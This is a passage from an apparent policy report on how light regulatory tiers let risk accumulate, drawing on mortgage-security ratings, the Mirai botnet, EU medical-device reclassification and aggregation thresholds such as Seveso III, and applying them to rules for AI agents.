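Some of the damage came from misclassification. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that rating standards for mortgage securities fell progressively from the start of 2005 to mid-2007. Among deals with the same initial rating, those with visibly riskier mortgages did worse, as did those with many poorly documented loans. A more careful agency could have rated these deals lower without considering the rest of the market.

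The ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were worse. To make a CDO, a securities firm pooled lower-rated tranches from many mortgage securities and divided the pool into new tranches, some of which were rated AAA. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the rating agencies assumed that the pooled securities were unlikely to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds ten securities, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its senior tranche loses money if four or more fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1.3%. If all ten securities depend on the same house prices and fail together, the chance is 10%. *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* cites five studies showing that CDOs of this kind performed extremely badly. The agencies' mistake was about correlation, but it made each individual rating wrong, so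 it still counts as misclassification.

Ordinary AAA mortgage securities did much better than their reputation suggests. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that they had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, and judged the misrating "modest". AAA securities built from subprime loans (loans to less creditworthy borrowers) lost only 0.42%, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Losses on all privately issued US mortgage securities came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

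An investor with a little money in such securities could absorb an average loss of 2.3%. A bank with $500 of them and $8 of capital would lose $11.50, which would more than wipe out its capital unless its earnings covered the difference. So a rating could be roughly right while the risk weight was too low for a bank that held little else. The danger depended on how much each bank held, how many other banks held the same thing, and how quickly their lenders could ask for their money back.

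The low loss figures should be read with some caution. They run to 2013, after governments had spent trillions supporting the financial system, and losses would probably have been larger without that help. They also cover mortgage securities rather than CDOs. So nobody can reliably say what percentage of the crisis each cause explains. The agencies may still deserve blame, but wrong ratings alone don't explain why losses of this size nearly brought down the banking system.

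Risk weights were also just one of several causes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the collapse of the housing bubble triggered the crisis, and blamed the bubble on low interest rates, easy credit, weak regulation and toxic mortgages. Three dissenting commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, distinguished their account from single-cause explanations.

### The total that regulators did not limit

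The Recourse Rule did contain a limit on quantity. It applied to certain interest-only strips, which are claims on some of the interest from a pool of loans. If a bank's strips exceeded 25% of its core capital, it had to deduct the excess from that capital. A bank with $320 of core capital and $100 of strips, for example, had to deduct $20. Most organisations that commented on the limit opposed it.

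The regulators limited these strips because their value could fall sharply. They set no similar limit for AAA tranches, which is understandable if each asset is considered alone. But the low weight encouraged banks to buy more of those tranches. Even the limit on strips applied to each bank separately, so it could not prevent many banks from holding the same assets, which is the danger in the model by Beale and colleagues.

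Several commenters had also doubted the ratings, partly because the bank that wanted a good rating was paying for it. The regulators answered that investors relied on ratings, and that this kept the agencies honest. Investors and regulators could each check less because the other trusted the ratings, much like the two valves at Three Mile Island. Still, Jones thought the alternative of letting banks rate their own assets would have been "terrible".

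### Household devices and the Mirai attacks

Mirai was malicious software that took over poorly secured cameras, routers, video recorders and printers so that attackers could use them all to attack one target. Antonakakis, April and colleagues estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of late 2016 and 600,000 at its peak. They recorded more than 15,000 attacks in five months.

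In September 2016, an attack flooded the website of security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of data a second. If 250,000 devices took part, each sent an average of about 2.5 megabits a second, less than many video streams use. On 21 October, attacks on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. The attackers were probably targeting gaming services, including PlayStation's, and affected Dyn's other customers by accident.

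A single insecure camera can harm its owner, for instance by letting a stranger watch the house, so some of these products deserved stricter treatment even on their own. But taking Netflix offline required hundreds of thousands of devices and someone to coordinate them, so Mirai is a case of accumulated risk that also depended on an attacker.

There were also fewer separate decisions behind the infections than there were infected devices, because the market shares and design choices of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. A regulator could have removed much of the danger by dealing with those few companies, but the people harmed might have lived in another country. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices in the first wave, while about half of the targets were in the US.

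### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU responded to insecure devices with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Most products fall into the Act's default class, which lets manufacturers assess their own products and declare that they comply. Products that the Act lists as "important" or "critical" face stricter procedures. The "important" list includes routers and security cameras, the devices best known from Mirai. Manufacturers can still assess these devices themselves if they fully apply recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them.

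The default class has looser rules than the others about who checks the product, but the basic security requirements apply to every class. The AI Act's lowest tier loosens the checks and also removes nearly all the requirements.

As of December 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act applies only in part. It entered into force in December 2024, but its main requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance, published in July, is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples. The articles on outside assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). Manufacturers don't yet have to assess default products under the Act, so there is no record of how well self-assessment works.

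However, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited weaknesses since 11 September, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting platform opened the same day, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. Many manufacturers now report to the same place, where someone could notice that attackers are using several brands of camera at once. But a manufacturer reports only after it learns of an attack, and the reports don't provide a running count of insecure devices.

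### Whether the mechanism holds for AI agents

The cases suggest that lighter rules for a low-risk tier lower costs, that lower costs increase the number of things in that tier, and that nobody is responsible for tracking the total. The evidence for each step is uneven.

| Step | Mortgage securities | Household devices |
|---|---|---|
| A light tier lowers costs | Clear, since capital fell from $8 to $1.60 per $100 | Partial, since weak rules let manufacturers skip security work |
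| Lower costs raise numbers | Supported by the studies of bank holdings and conduits | Uncertain, because people might have bought as many devices at slightly higher prices |
| Nobody watches the total | Mostly true, since the quantity limit covered only some strips | Largely true, since devices and victims were often in different countries |

A bank needs more capital for every extra dollar it holds, but an AI provider pays most of its compliance costs once per product. If meeting the high-risk requirements cost €500,000 (an invented figure), a provider with ten million copies would pay 5 cents per copy, while one with 1,000 copies would pay €500 per copy. The light tier therefore makes the most difference to small products, although the worry about accumulation is mainly about large ones. Human oversight is an exception, because the cost of paying people to supervise an agent rises with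 the amount of work it does. That gives companies a reason to prefer tasks that don't legally require oversight.

The rapid growth of personal agents isn't evidence that a light tier attracted them either. Muse gained its first users in the US and Canada, where the AI Act's tiers don't govern its use, evidently because people wanted the product. A light tier may still allow such growth without causing it.

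Agents can also multiply faster than mortgage securities, because a security needs borrowers and houses behind it, while a copy of an agent needs only computing power. But a provider can often correct or switch off every copy remotely, and banks had no equivalent way to repair a bad mortgage security. Remote repair helped Deutsche Telekom in November 2016, when an attack on its routers caused an outage and the company used automatic updates to fix them fairly quickly.

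The largest difference may be how trouble spreads. Banks had borrowed heavily, so a fall in prices forced them to sell, which pushed prices down further. A grocery assistant that makes a bad purchase doesn't force another assistant to make one. Agents that move savings between accounts are closer to the banking case, because withdrawals can weaken a bank and prompt more withdrawals. The mechanism is therefore plausible for some low-tier agents, but the history of mortgage securities doesn't apply to all of them.

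### What a record of failures can prove

The banking crisis shows that a low tier *can* help a systemic danger grow. It can't show how often this happens, because people investigate failures. Black and Baldwin list septic tanks, dry cleaners and small oil containers among the sites that environmental regulators treat as low-risk, and no one opens an official inquiry when such a site causes no harm.

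Suppose 20 of 1,000 low tiers end in disaster. A historian studies these 20 and finds that in 18, numbers had grown quickly while nobody watched the total. The historian can't tell from these cases alone whether the pattern helps predict disaster, because that depends on how many of the 980 harmless tiers grew the same way. If 882 did, the disaster rate would be 2% with or without the pattern, so the pattern would not help predict disaster. If only 98 did, the rate would be about 16% with the pattern and 0.2% without it.

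Several studies do count items that caused no trouble. Ospina and Uhlig included mortgage securities that paid in full, and the studies of medical AI included devices that nobody recalled. These counts correct the bias within one category, but they don't compare many categories. The FDA's decision on surgical mesh comes a little closer to such a comparison, since it covered many groups of mesh and reclassified only a few.

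Regulators' later decisions are an imperfect substitute for such a count. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, US bank regulators raised the risk weights for certain mortgage-related assets in 2013 but left others unchanged, including those for securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had rescued both companies in 2008, so an unchanged weight doesn't prove that a category was harmless.

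A fairer test would start with every low-risk tier in several laws on a fixed date, before anyone knew which ones would cause trouble. Researchers could follow each tier for 20 years and record how fast it grew, whether any authority tracked the total, and what harm occurred. They would also need to record how much the lighter regulation saved, since a tier that caused one serious failure might still have been worth having.

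## The cost of moving whole groups into a higher class

When a tier's rules are too light for its products, the simplest remedy is to move those products into a stricter tier. The EU has done this on a large scale with in vitro diagnostics, tests on samples from the body, such as HIV and pregnancy tests. Its experience gives some idea of the burden a similar move might create for AI.

### Medical tests and the shortage of reviewers

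Under the old EU directive, most makers of tests could declare their own products compliant. Only a few kinds of test needed approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority designates to assess products. The new regulation, which took effect in May 2022, has four classes, from A to D, and requires this approval for almost every test above class A. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) compared the two systems eight months before the change.

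| | Old directive | New regulation, as of September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the market | About 40,000 | About 31,000 expected |
| Tests that need a notified body | About 3,300 (8%) | Over 24,000 (78%) |
| Notified bodies | 22, or 18 after Brexit | 6, with 11 applications pending |

Each notified body would have gone from handling about 180 tests to about 4,000. One certificate can cover dozens of tests, so the work would have grown less than the number of tests. Still, notified bodies had issued only 31 certificates under the new rules, and none for class D, the riskiest. An assessment took about a year, and makers then needed around six months to get their tests ready for sale.

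Legislators gave existing tests more time to comply in 2022 and again in 2024. The deadlines now run from the end of 2027 for the riskiest tests to the end of 2029 for the least risky, more than seven years after the regulation took effect. New tests had to meet the stricter rules from the start, while older ones that no outside body had ever examined stayed on sale.

Capacity has since grown. BSI (2025), itself a notified body, counted 1,163 certificates for tests in December 2024, up from 270 in May 2022.

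### Withdrawals and shortages

MedTech Europe's *Survey report analysing the availability of in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2021) forecast that up to 22% of tests would disappear whatever happened, and in the worst case only 24% would remain. The survey covered about 90% of the market by revenue. But MedTech Europe is the industry's trade association, and its members had a reason to predict trouble. The extensions also meant that the worst-case forecast was never tested.

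Nobody knows how many products the reforms have removed. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices and Regulation (EU)2017/746* (2025), there was no reliable count of products before the reforms, and the database meant to provide one is still incomplete. The pandemic also disrupted supplies during the same period.

The indirect evidence, which covers medical devices as well as tests, is mixed. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities about interruptions in supply that could seriously harm patients. The Commission's evaluation records only 40 such warnings, about a third of them for products with no alternative. But 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages. National authorities had also granted 750 exemptions for devices and 49 for tests because patients or public health needed the products,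 though some exemptions covered the same product in several countries.

The number of tests withdrawn is also a poor measure of lost care. At a university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, 58% of the laboratory's tests were made in-house, modified, or used for a purpose their makers hadn't approved, but these tests produced only about 2% of its results. Losing some of them would affect few results, but most of the tests the laboratory made itself had no commercial alternative, and one of them might be the only option for a patient with a rare disease.

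The benefits are just as hard to measure. Legislators tightened the rules after serious failures, including breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with industrial silicone. Authorities now check more than eight times as many product samples as before, and the Commission knows of no major safety crisis since the reforms. But most devices on the market predate the reforms, so it is too early to attribute this record to the higher classes. PIP's implants had also passed an outside review by a notified body, but the company used a different silicone from the one that body had approved.

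### Rule 11 and medical software

A sister regulation moved many other medical devices, including software, into higher classes. Under its Rule 11, software is in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I, where makers generally assess their own products. An app that recommends exercises for back pain would probably be in class IIa, and one that looks for strokes in brain scans would probably be in class III.

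The rule depends on how bad the consequences of a decision could be but not on how likely they are, so it measures something closer to hazard than risk. As a result, almost no medical software is in class I, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

Rule 11 also affects which software is high-risk under the AI Act, because AI software that counts as a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. If the back-pain app used AI, it would be in the stricter tier of both laws. In the 2026 negotiations over the Act, the European Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into device law. The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and it prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*.

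### Attempts to loosen the rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax both device regulations. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would abolish the five-year limit on certificates, reduce the role of notified bodies for low- and medium-risk products, and lower the class of some software. The Commission expects the changes to save more than €3 billion a year. It did no impact assessment, arguing that its simplifications had no viable alternatives, which is a weak reason to skip one for a change of this size.

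Most of the savings the European Commission could quantify come from easing duties within a class. Its *Cost-savings* (2025) attributes €1.1 billion a year to ending routine sampling of technical files after certification. The Commission could not reliably estimate the savings from changing Rule 11, and lawyers disagree about how much software the change would affect. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* suggests that significantly more software could move to class I, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all software will stay in class IIa or above. The classes for medical tests would not change.

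The proposal is not yet law. Member states broadly welcomed it, but several were wary of the cumulative impact of the simplifications, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). This is the same worry about accumulation, applied to small cuts in regulation. In June the Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that a vote would take place in December.

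The FDA also moved towards lighter rules in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that helps doctors make decisions. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review the reasons for it. Some wearables that estimate blood pressure can also avoid device regulation if their makers sell them only for wellness. The agency wanted to encourage innovation and remove unnecessary regulation from low-risk products. One objection is that people tend to accept a computer's single answer without checking it, a danger the FDA had stressed in its 2022 guidance.

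### What the AI Act's high-risk tier might cost

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that making an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, meet the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, and the companies using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

These estimates look low compared with the cost of certifying medical tests. Ten makers of tests told the European Commission that their most recent product certificate cost about €110,000 on average, including technical documents, performance data and staff time. The comparison is imperfect because a medical test needs evidence that most AI systems don't. Still, the Commission now acknowledges that it did not anticipate the administrative burden the device reforms created, and its AI figures are also forecasts.

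Doubt about which tier applies adds to the cost. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, examined 106 company AI systems under the proposed Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. If every provider in doubt chose the higher tier, 58% of the systems would be treated as high-risk, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The Commission's later draft guidelines may have settled some of the unclear cases.

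Legislators have also had to postpone the Act's high-risk requirements, much as they did with the device regulations. According to European Parliament Research, the 2026 amendments responded both to the late standards and to problems in setting up national governance.

### The case for light tiers

Every low-risk product that goes to an expert reviewer takes time from a riskier one. Class B tests, which pose a moderate risk to individuals and a low risk to public health, make up about 60% of those that need a notified body, while class D, the riskiest class, makes up 5%. If notified bodies could assess 2,000 tests a year (an invented figure), they could finish the 1,200 or so class D tests in about seven months. If they took all 24,000 tests in random order, the average class D test would wait six years. The EU's staggered deadlines reduce this problem by putting the riskiest tests first,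 but they don't add reviewers, and AI regulators are short of staff too.

A higher class can also harm people by keeping useful products off the market, and this harm is easy to overlook. A patient injured by a faulty device may appear in an incident report, but one whose illness goes undetected because a company dropped a test probably won't. Official inquiries therefore tend to make light tiers look worse than they are. An AI assistant that helps a disabled person shop without relying on a relative might never reach the market if its provider had to meet requirements designed for recruitment software.

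Small companies, which often make the niche products that have no substitute, probably face higher costs in proportion to their size. In the European Commission's survey, large manufacturers paid 165% more than smaller ones for their latest certificate of one common type. If a large manufacturer had ten times the sales of a small one, it would have paid about a quarter as much per euro of sales. The real ratio is unknown because the Commission had too little data to compare costs with company size, and large firms may make riskier devices.

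### Poor preparation or the class itself

Defenders of higher classes can reply that the EU prepared badly. It set a start date for the new rules before enough notified bodies existed, and then the pandemic made on-site audits impossible. Designating a notified body for tests took 1,166 days on average, though the most recent designation took 686. Manufacturers also contributed to the delays. In the Commission's survey, 71% of notified bodies reported that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluations they received were incomplete or inaccurate, and over half of the applications notified bodies refused were for products outside their remit.

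This reply explains the queues well. By 2025, stakeholders no longer considered the number of notified bodies a main problem for medical devices, although the outlook for tests was less certain. A government that trained reviewers and published standards before raising a class could avoid much of the disruption.

Poor preparation does not explain all the delays and lost products. Manufacturers who discontinued devices often blamed low sales or revenue that did not justify the cost of approval. More reviewers would shorten the wait, but they would not make a rarely used test profitable. The Commission also considers some requirements disproportionate to the risk. Poor preparation seems to be common too, since legislators have postponed parts of the two device regulations and the AI Act. Moving AI agents into a higher class would therefore probably cause some delay and the loss of some products,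 even with a better plan.

### The faults a higher class can correct

A higher class can correct a misclassification if the extra scrutiny would reveal the fault. In Class III, pelvic mesh would have needed clinical data before surgeons used it, and with a more severe hazard rating, MCAS would have needed a backup for its sensor. When such a fault could kill or maim, a stricter class is often worth the added burden.

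Moving a whole group into a higher class does much less to stop risk from accumulating. If the EU moved grocery assistants to the high-risk tier, each provider would have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. All the copies of an assistant could meet these requirements and still order rice on the same afternoon.

Shared faults are a partial exception, because one good test of a model could reveal a fault shared by all ten million copies. Regulators already classify medical tests by their risk to public health as well as to the individual. A faulty test for screening donated blood, for instance, could lead to infections in many people who never took it. But reviewers still look for defects in one product, not for harm from many sound products acting together.

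A higher class could make correlated failures worse by driving small providers out of the market. Suppose ten providers each run a million assistants, and each assistant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful error each day. Errors have a correlation of 0.01 between assistants from the same provider and none between providers. The average correlation is then about 0.001, and the daily total has a mean of 100 errors and a standard deviation of about 1,000. If compliance costs leave only two providers, each with five million assistants, the average correlation rises to about 0.005. Even if stricter testing halves each assistant's chance of error, the standard deviation rises to about 1,600. Households would suffer half as many errors on average, but the errors would cluster more, and the worst days could bring many more of them than before.

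## Rules that add up small quantities

Moving grocery assistants into a higher tier would burden providers that have 5,000 customers as well as those that have ten million. An aggregation rule avoids this by adding up small quantities and applying only when the total reaches a threshold. Legislators have written such rules for chemicals and online platforms, the UK is preparing one for electricity, and US regulators tried one for radioactive materials in 1990.

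### Chemicals on one site

The rule for chemical sites comes from *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The directive sets two thresholds, in tonnes, for each dangerous substance. A site has basic duties once it reaches the lower threshold and heavier duties once it reaches the upper one.

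A site can also qualify without reaching the threshold for any single substance. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, *q*, by its threshold, *Q*, and adds up the fractions:

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + *q*₃/*Q*₃ + …

If the total is 1 or more, the duties apply. The European Union set the thresholds at 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine, and at 1 and 2 tonnes for arsenic pentoxide. A factory with 12 tonnes of bromine and half a tonne of arsenic pentoxide has 60% and 50% of the lower thresholds, so its total is

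12/20 + 0.5/1 = 1.1

and it has the basic duties. With the upper thresholds the total is only 0.37, so it escapes the heavier ones.

Dividing each quantity by the substance's threshold makes different substances comparable, so half a tonne of arsenic pentoxide counts for almost as much as 12 tonnes of bromine. Dioxins are also weighted by toxicity, so a kilogram of the least toxic ones on the list counts as 0.3 grams of the most toxic.

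Operators do the sum three times, once each for health, fire and explosion, and environmental dangers. Bromine and arsenic pentoxide are both toxic to inhale, so they count together. If the factory replaced the arsenic pentoxide with a non-toxic flammable gas at 50% of its threshold, the totals would be 0.6 for health and 0.5 for fire, and the operator would have no duties under the directive. Separate totals can understate the danger, since a gas fire might burst a tank of bromine.

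Operators can ignore a substance if they hold 2% of its threshold or less (400 kilograms for bromine) and its location means it couldn't start a major accident elsewhere on the site. Ignored amounts can still add up. A site with 60 substances at 2% each would have a true total of 1.2, but its operator might be able to leave out all of them.

The sum covers only one site, so a company with 60% of the bromine threshold at each of two distant factories has no extra duties. This is reasonable because a leak at one factory won't reach the other. Distance doesn't protect copies of an AI agent in this way, because one faulty update can reach all of them on the same day.

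### Radiation "below regulatory concern"

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tried to limit the total harm that a lightly regulated activity could cause. Its policy, published in the Federal Register (1990), dealt with practices that it might exempt from some or all controls, such as selling products that contain a little radioactive material or disposing of very weakly radioactive waste outside licensed sites. It set three criteria:

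- The people most exposed to a practice should receive less than 10 millirem a year on average. A return flight across the US gives about 5.
- For widely distributed items, such as consumer products, the limit was 1 millirem. This was an interim figure until the NRC knew more about people's exposure to several sources at once.
- The doses of everyone exposed should add up to less than 1,000 person-rem a year, which is equivalent to 100,000 people receiving 10 millirem each or a million people receiving 1 millirem.

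The NRC assumed that 10,000 person-rem would cause about five fatal cancers, so a practice at the collective limit would cause one death every two years on average. A practice above the limits could still get an exemption, but only after closer analysis.

To qualify easily for light regulation, a practice had to be nearly harmless both to each person and in total. The AI Act's classification test has no equivalent of the collective limit. The NRC also expected applicants to estimate how many units of a product there would be. It promised to define practices broadly and to stop companies from avoiding controls by splitting up radioactive material, which it called "fractionation".

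However, applicants could leave out anyone who received less than 0.1 millirem a year. If a product gave 0.09 millirem to each of 250 million Americans, the collective dose would be 22,500 person-rem. By the NRC's own assumption, about 11 people a year would die, but the official total would be zero. The NRC argued that including such tiny doses would give a false impression of certainty. This was a fair point, because a national scientific committee had said it did not know whether even 100 millirads a year, roughly a thousand times as much, was harmful.

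The collective limit also applied to each practice separately. NRC Commissioner Curtiss objected that exempting about 15 practices near the limit could together cause 5 to 10 cases of harm to health every year. He wanted a limit of 100 person-rem. His objection applies to any aggregation rule, because items just below the threshold can also accumulate.

The policy didn't last. By September 1990, Congress was considering bills that would let states regulate waste the agency had exempted, according to a letter from the NRC (1990). The agency suspended the policy in July 1991 and tried to negotiate a consensus, but gave up in December because it could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in 1992, and the NRC (1993) formally withdrew it in August 1993. In *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, Sadowitz and Graham (1995) blame public objections for the policy's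 failure.

The NRC kept its power to exempt materials case by case, so the revocation removed the collective limit but not the exemptions. The episode is therefore weak evidence against adding up small risks. It suggests that the public may reject a rule that openly states how much harm is acceptable, even if the amount is small.

### Household appliances and the power grid

The UK's planned rule for electricity is the closest to a rule for AI agents, because it adds up the demand from devices that a company controls remotely. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a company that can control at least 300 megawatts (MW) of demand from car chargers, heat pumps, batteries and similar appliances would become an operator of an essential service, and would have to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The government's factsheet, *Large load controllers*, gives an example in which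 an attack on a company that controls 500 MW causes a sudden drop in demand when the grid is already under strain.

Under draft guidance from DESNZ (2026), the UK's energy department, a company adds up the manufacturers' stated maximum capacity for all the appliances it can control, not the power they normally use. A typical home car charger has a maximum of about 7 kilowatts, so roughly 43,000 chargers would reach the threshold. If all ten million grocery assistants were in Britain, fewer than one in 200 would need to control a charger for their combined capacity to reach it. Maximum capacity is the better measure because an attacker or a faulty update could switch on every charger at once.

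Companies below 300 MW would still have some duties. Those that control household appliances would generally need a licence with cyber security conditions, although DESNZ's *proposed class exemptions from the requirement to hold a load control licence* (2026) would remove this requirement for some groups. The authorities could also designate a smaller company as an essential service. A company that reached 300 MW would have three months to notify the authorities.

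The threshold applies to each company, so it could miss a large total. According to DESNZ's June consultation, *Large Load Controllers* (2026), Britain had 2.5 gigawatts of flexible demand from consumers in 2023. Nine companies with about 278 MW each could have controlled all of it without any reaching the 300 MW threshold. If they all used the same software supplier, one attack might affect all nine. The Bill would also cover intermediaries that can change or process a controller's signals, but it's unclear whether a supplier to nine small companies would have to add their capacity together.

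The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In June, DESNZ expected the rules to take effect around autumn 2027 and proposed giving large companies until the end of 2029 to comply fully. A House of Lords committee thinks the Bill doesn't go far enough, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). Until the Bill takes effect, these companies have no cyber security duties in legislation.

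### Large online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, has to assess its systemic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. Platforms publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission designates those that reach the threshold.

The count applies to each service separately, so a company with two platforms of 30 million users each could avoid designation. Grocery assistants probably wouldn't qualify as platforms, however many there were, because they don't publish their users' content. Counting users makes sense when the concern is how many people see something, but less so for agents, because one user's agent could place thousands of orders.

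### What to count for AI agents

Regulators could measure the total in at least five ways.

| Measure | Who has the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The agent's provider | One copy may serve a single person or a whole company |
| Users | The agent's provider | It leaves out what the agent is allowed to do |
| Spending authority | The agent's provider, or a bank that enforces the cap | It leaves out harm that costs the owner nothing |
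| Actions per day | The agent's provider, and partly the businesses that deal with it | A price check counts as much as a bank transfer, unless the actions have weights |
| Share of agents on one model | Nobody, though each model's provider knows its own customers | Different models can still make the same mistakes |

A rule for agents would need separate sums for different dangers, as Seveso has, because no single measure fits them all. Total spending authority is a suitable measure for the risk of mistaken payments, and total actions per day for the risk of overloading a website. To combine the two, someone would have to decide how many price checks are as bad as a lost €100. Such comparisons are hard but not impossible. Black and Baldwin report that Scotland's environmental regulator developed a single method for scoring risks as different as waste, water pollution and emissions to air.

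### A rule for the grocery assistant

One version, with invented thresholds, would deal with mistaken payments. Regulators would add up all the agents running on the same underlying model, whichever company sold them. Let *C* be the most that these agents could spend by card in a week without asking a person, and *T* the most they could send by bank transfer. The rule would apply if

*C*/€1 billion + *T*/€200 million ≥ 1.

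Transfers have a lower threshold because they are harder to reverse. To set both figures, regulators would need evidence such as the number of disputed payments banks can handle in a week.

Suppose three million of the ten million owners let their assistant spend up to €200 a week without asking. That gives *C* = €600 million, or 60% of the card threshold. The other seven million approve every payment, so their assistants add nothing. Another company uses the same model for an agent that moves savings between accounts. Each of its 50,000 customers lets the agent transfer up to €2,000 a week, so *T* = €100 million, or 50% of the transfer threshold. The two shares add up to 1.1, so the rule applies even though neither company would have reached 1 alone.

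Like the UK's rule, this one counts what the agents could do, not what they usually do. A faulty agent might spend its whole allowance, so the allowance is a better guide to the worst week than average spending is. If the average assistant spends only €80 a week, though, the real total is much smaller, and providers would complain that the rule overstates it.

A website needs a different sum, the total number of requests per second divided by the number the site can handle. The supermarket website received 16,700 requests a second but could handle only 5,000, so its total is 3.3. The seven million cautious owners count as much as everyone else in this sum, because their assistants check prices just as often.

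This approach would benefit small providers. A shopping assistant for 5,000 disabled customers, with the same €200 allowance, would use up 0.1% of the card threshold. Under a version of Seveso's 2% rule, its provider could ignore the sum. As with chemicals, many small providers could together exceed the threshold, so an authority would still need to know roughly how many there were.

The rule could also be unfair to companies that rent a model. In the example, the household assistant was at 0.6 until a much smaller company launched a savings agent and took the total past 1. A chemical company controls everything on its site, but the company offering the assistant can't control who else rents the model. The fairest solution is probably to give the main duties to the model's provider, which profits from both companies and can correct a fault they share.

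### Who would hold the total

The model's provider can't do the sum alone, because it may know how much computing each customer uses but not how much money the customer's agents can spend. It could require customers to report their spending limits, but many model providers also sell assistants, and customers would have good reason not to give these figures to a competitor. Reporting them to a public authority would be safer, and in the EU the AI Office is the obvious candidate. Each company would need to report only its total card allowance and its total transfer allowance every quarter.

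Shops and banks also see some of this activity, because agents use their services. A supermarket can count the requests that reach its website, though it may not know which come from agents. Its count would include requests from agents that people run on their own computers with a downloaded model, which no provider could report. For overloaded websites, the business that receives the requests is therefore best placed to keep the total.

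### How a company could stay below the threshold

If regulators counted each company separately, the assistant's provider could divide its customers between two subsidiaries. Each would have €300 million of spending authority, or 30% of the threshold. Adding up spending authority by model would still count the full €600 million, because both subsidiaries use the same model. The rule on combined systems in the European Commission's draft guidelines would not apply, since it covers only combinations with a high-risk purpose.

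The provider could instead move half its customers to another model. If the two models differed enough, a single fault would be less likely to affect every assistant, and a lower count would be justified. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the danger would probably fall by less than the count. A company could also lower its count by adjusting a model slightly and renaming it. To prevent this, regulators would have to count all versions of a model together and define when a version becomes a new model.

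A provider could also remove its assistants from the sum by adding a confirmation button that most owners press without looking. Regulators could check for this by sending some owners an obviously wrong order and recording how many approve it.

Some ways of avoiding the rule would also reduce the danger. If the provider cut the assistant's weekly allowance from €200 to €150, the assistant's share would fall from 0.6 to 0.45 and the total from 1.1 to 0.95. The rule would no longer apply, but households would also have less money at risk. A good threshold makes it easier for companies to reduce the danger than to hide it, and a threshold based on spending authority does this better than one based on the number of companies or copies.

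### The routes a sum captures

Small risks can become large ones by four routes, and a sum works best for the one in which harms simply add up. The website is the clearest case because it has a known capacity and its requests are easy to count.

When agents fail together, a sum gives the size of the danger but not its probability. In the worked example, a fault in the shared model could cause agents to misspend or misdirect up to €700 million in a week. The sum would also leave out agents that run on different models but rely on the same price feed. Regulators could do another sum for the feed, but they would first have to know that many agents used it.

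The effect of interaction depends on how strongly agents react to one another, as well as on how many there are. Suppose that each early order for rice gives every other assistant a one in 20 million chance of ordering early too. With ten million copies, each early order leads to half another on average, so one early order becomes two in total. With 19 million copies the total is 20, and with 20 million the buying can continue until the shelves are empty. A limit on copies would therefore help if somebody had measured how strongly the assistants react. But if an update made each assistant twice as sensitive, ten million copies could empty the shelves too, even though the number of copies had not changed.

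A sum is almost no guide to dependence. Supermarkets could remove their tills over a decade while the number of copies, the allowances and the daily actions all stayed the same. A regulator would have to count the tills to track that change.

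## Duties for every tier and supervision of the whole system

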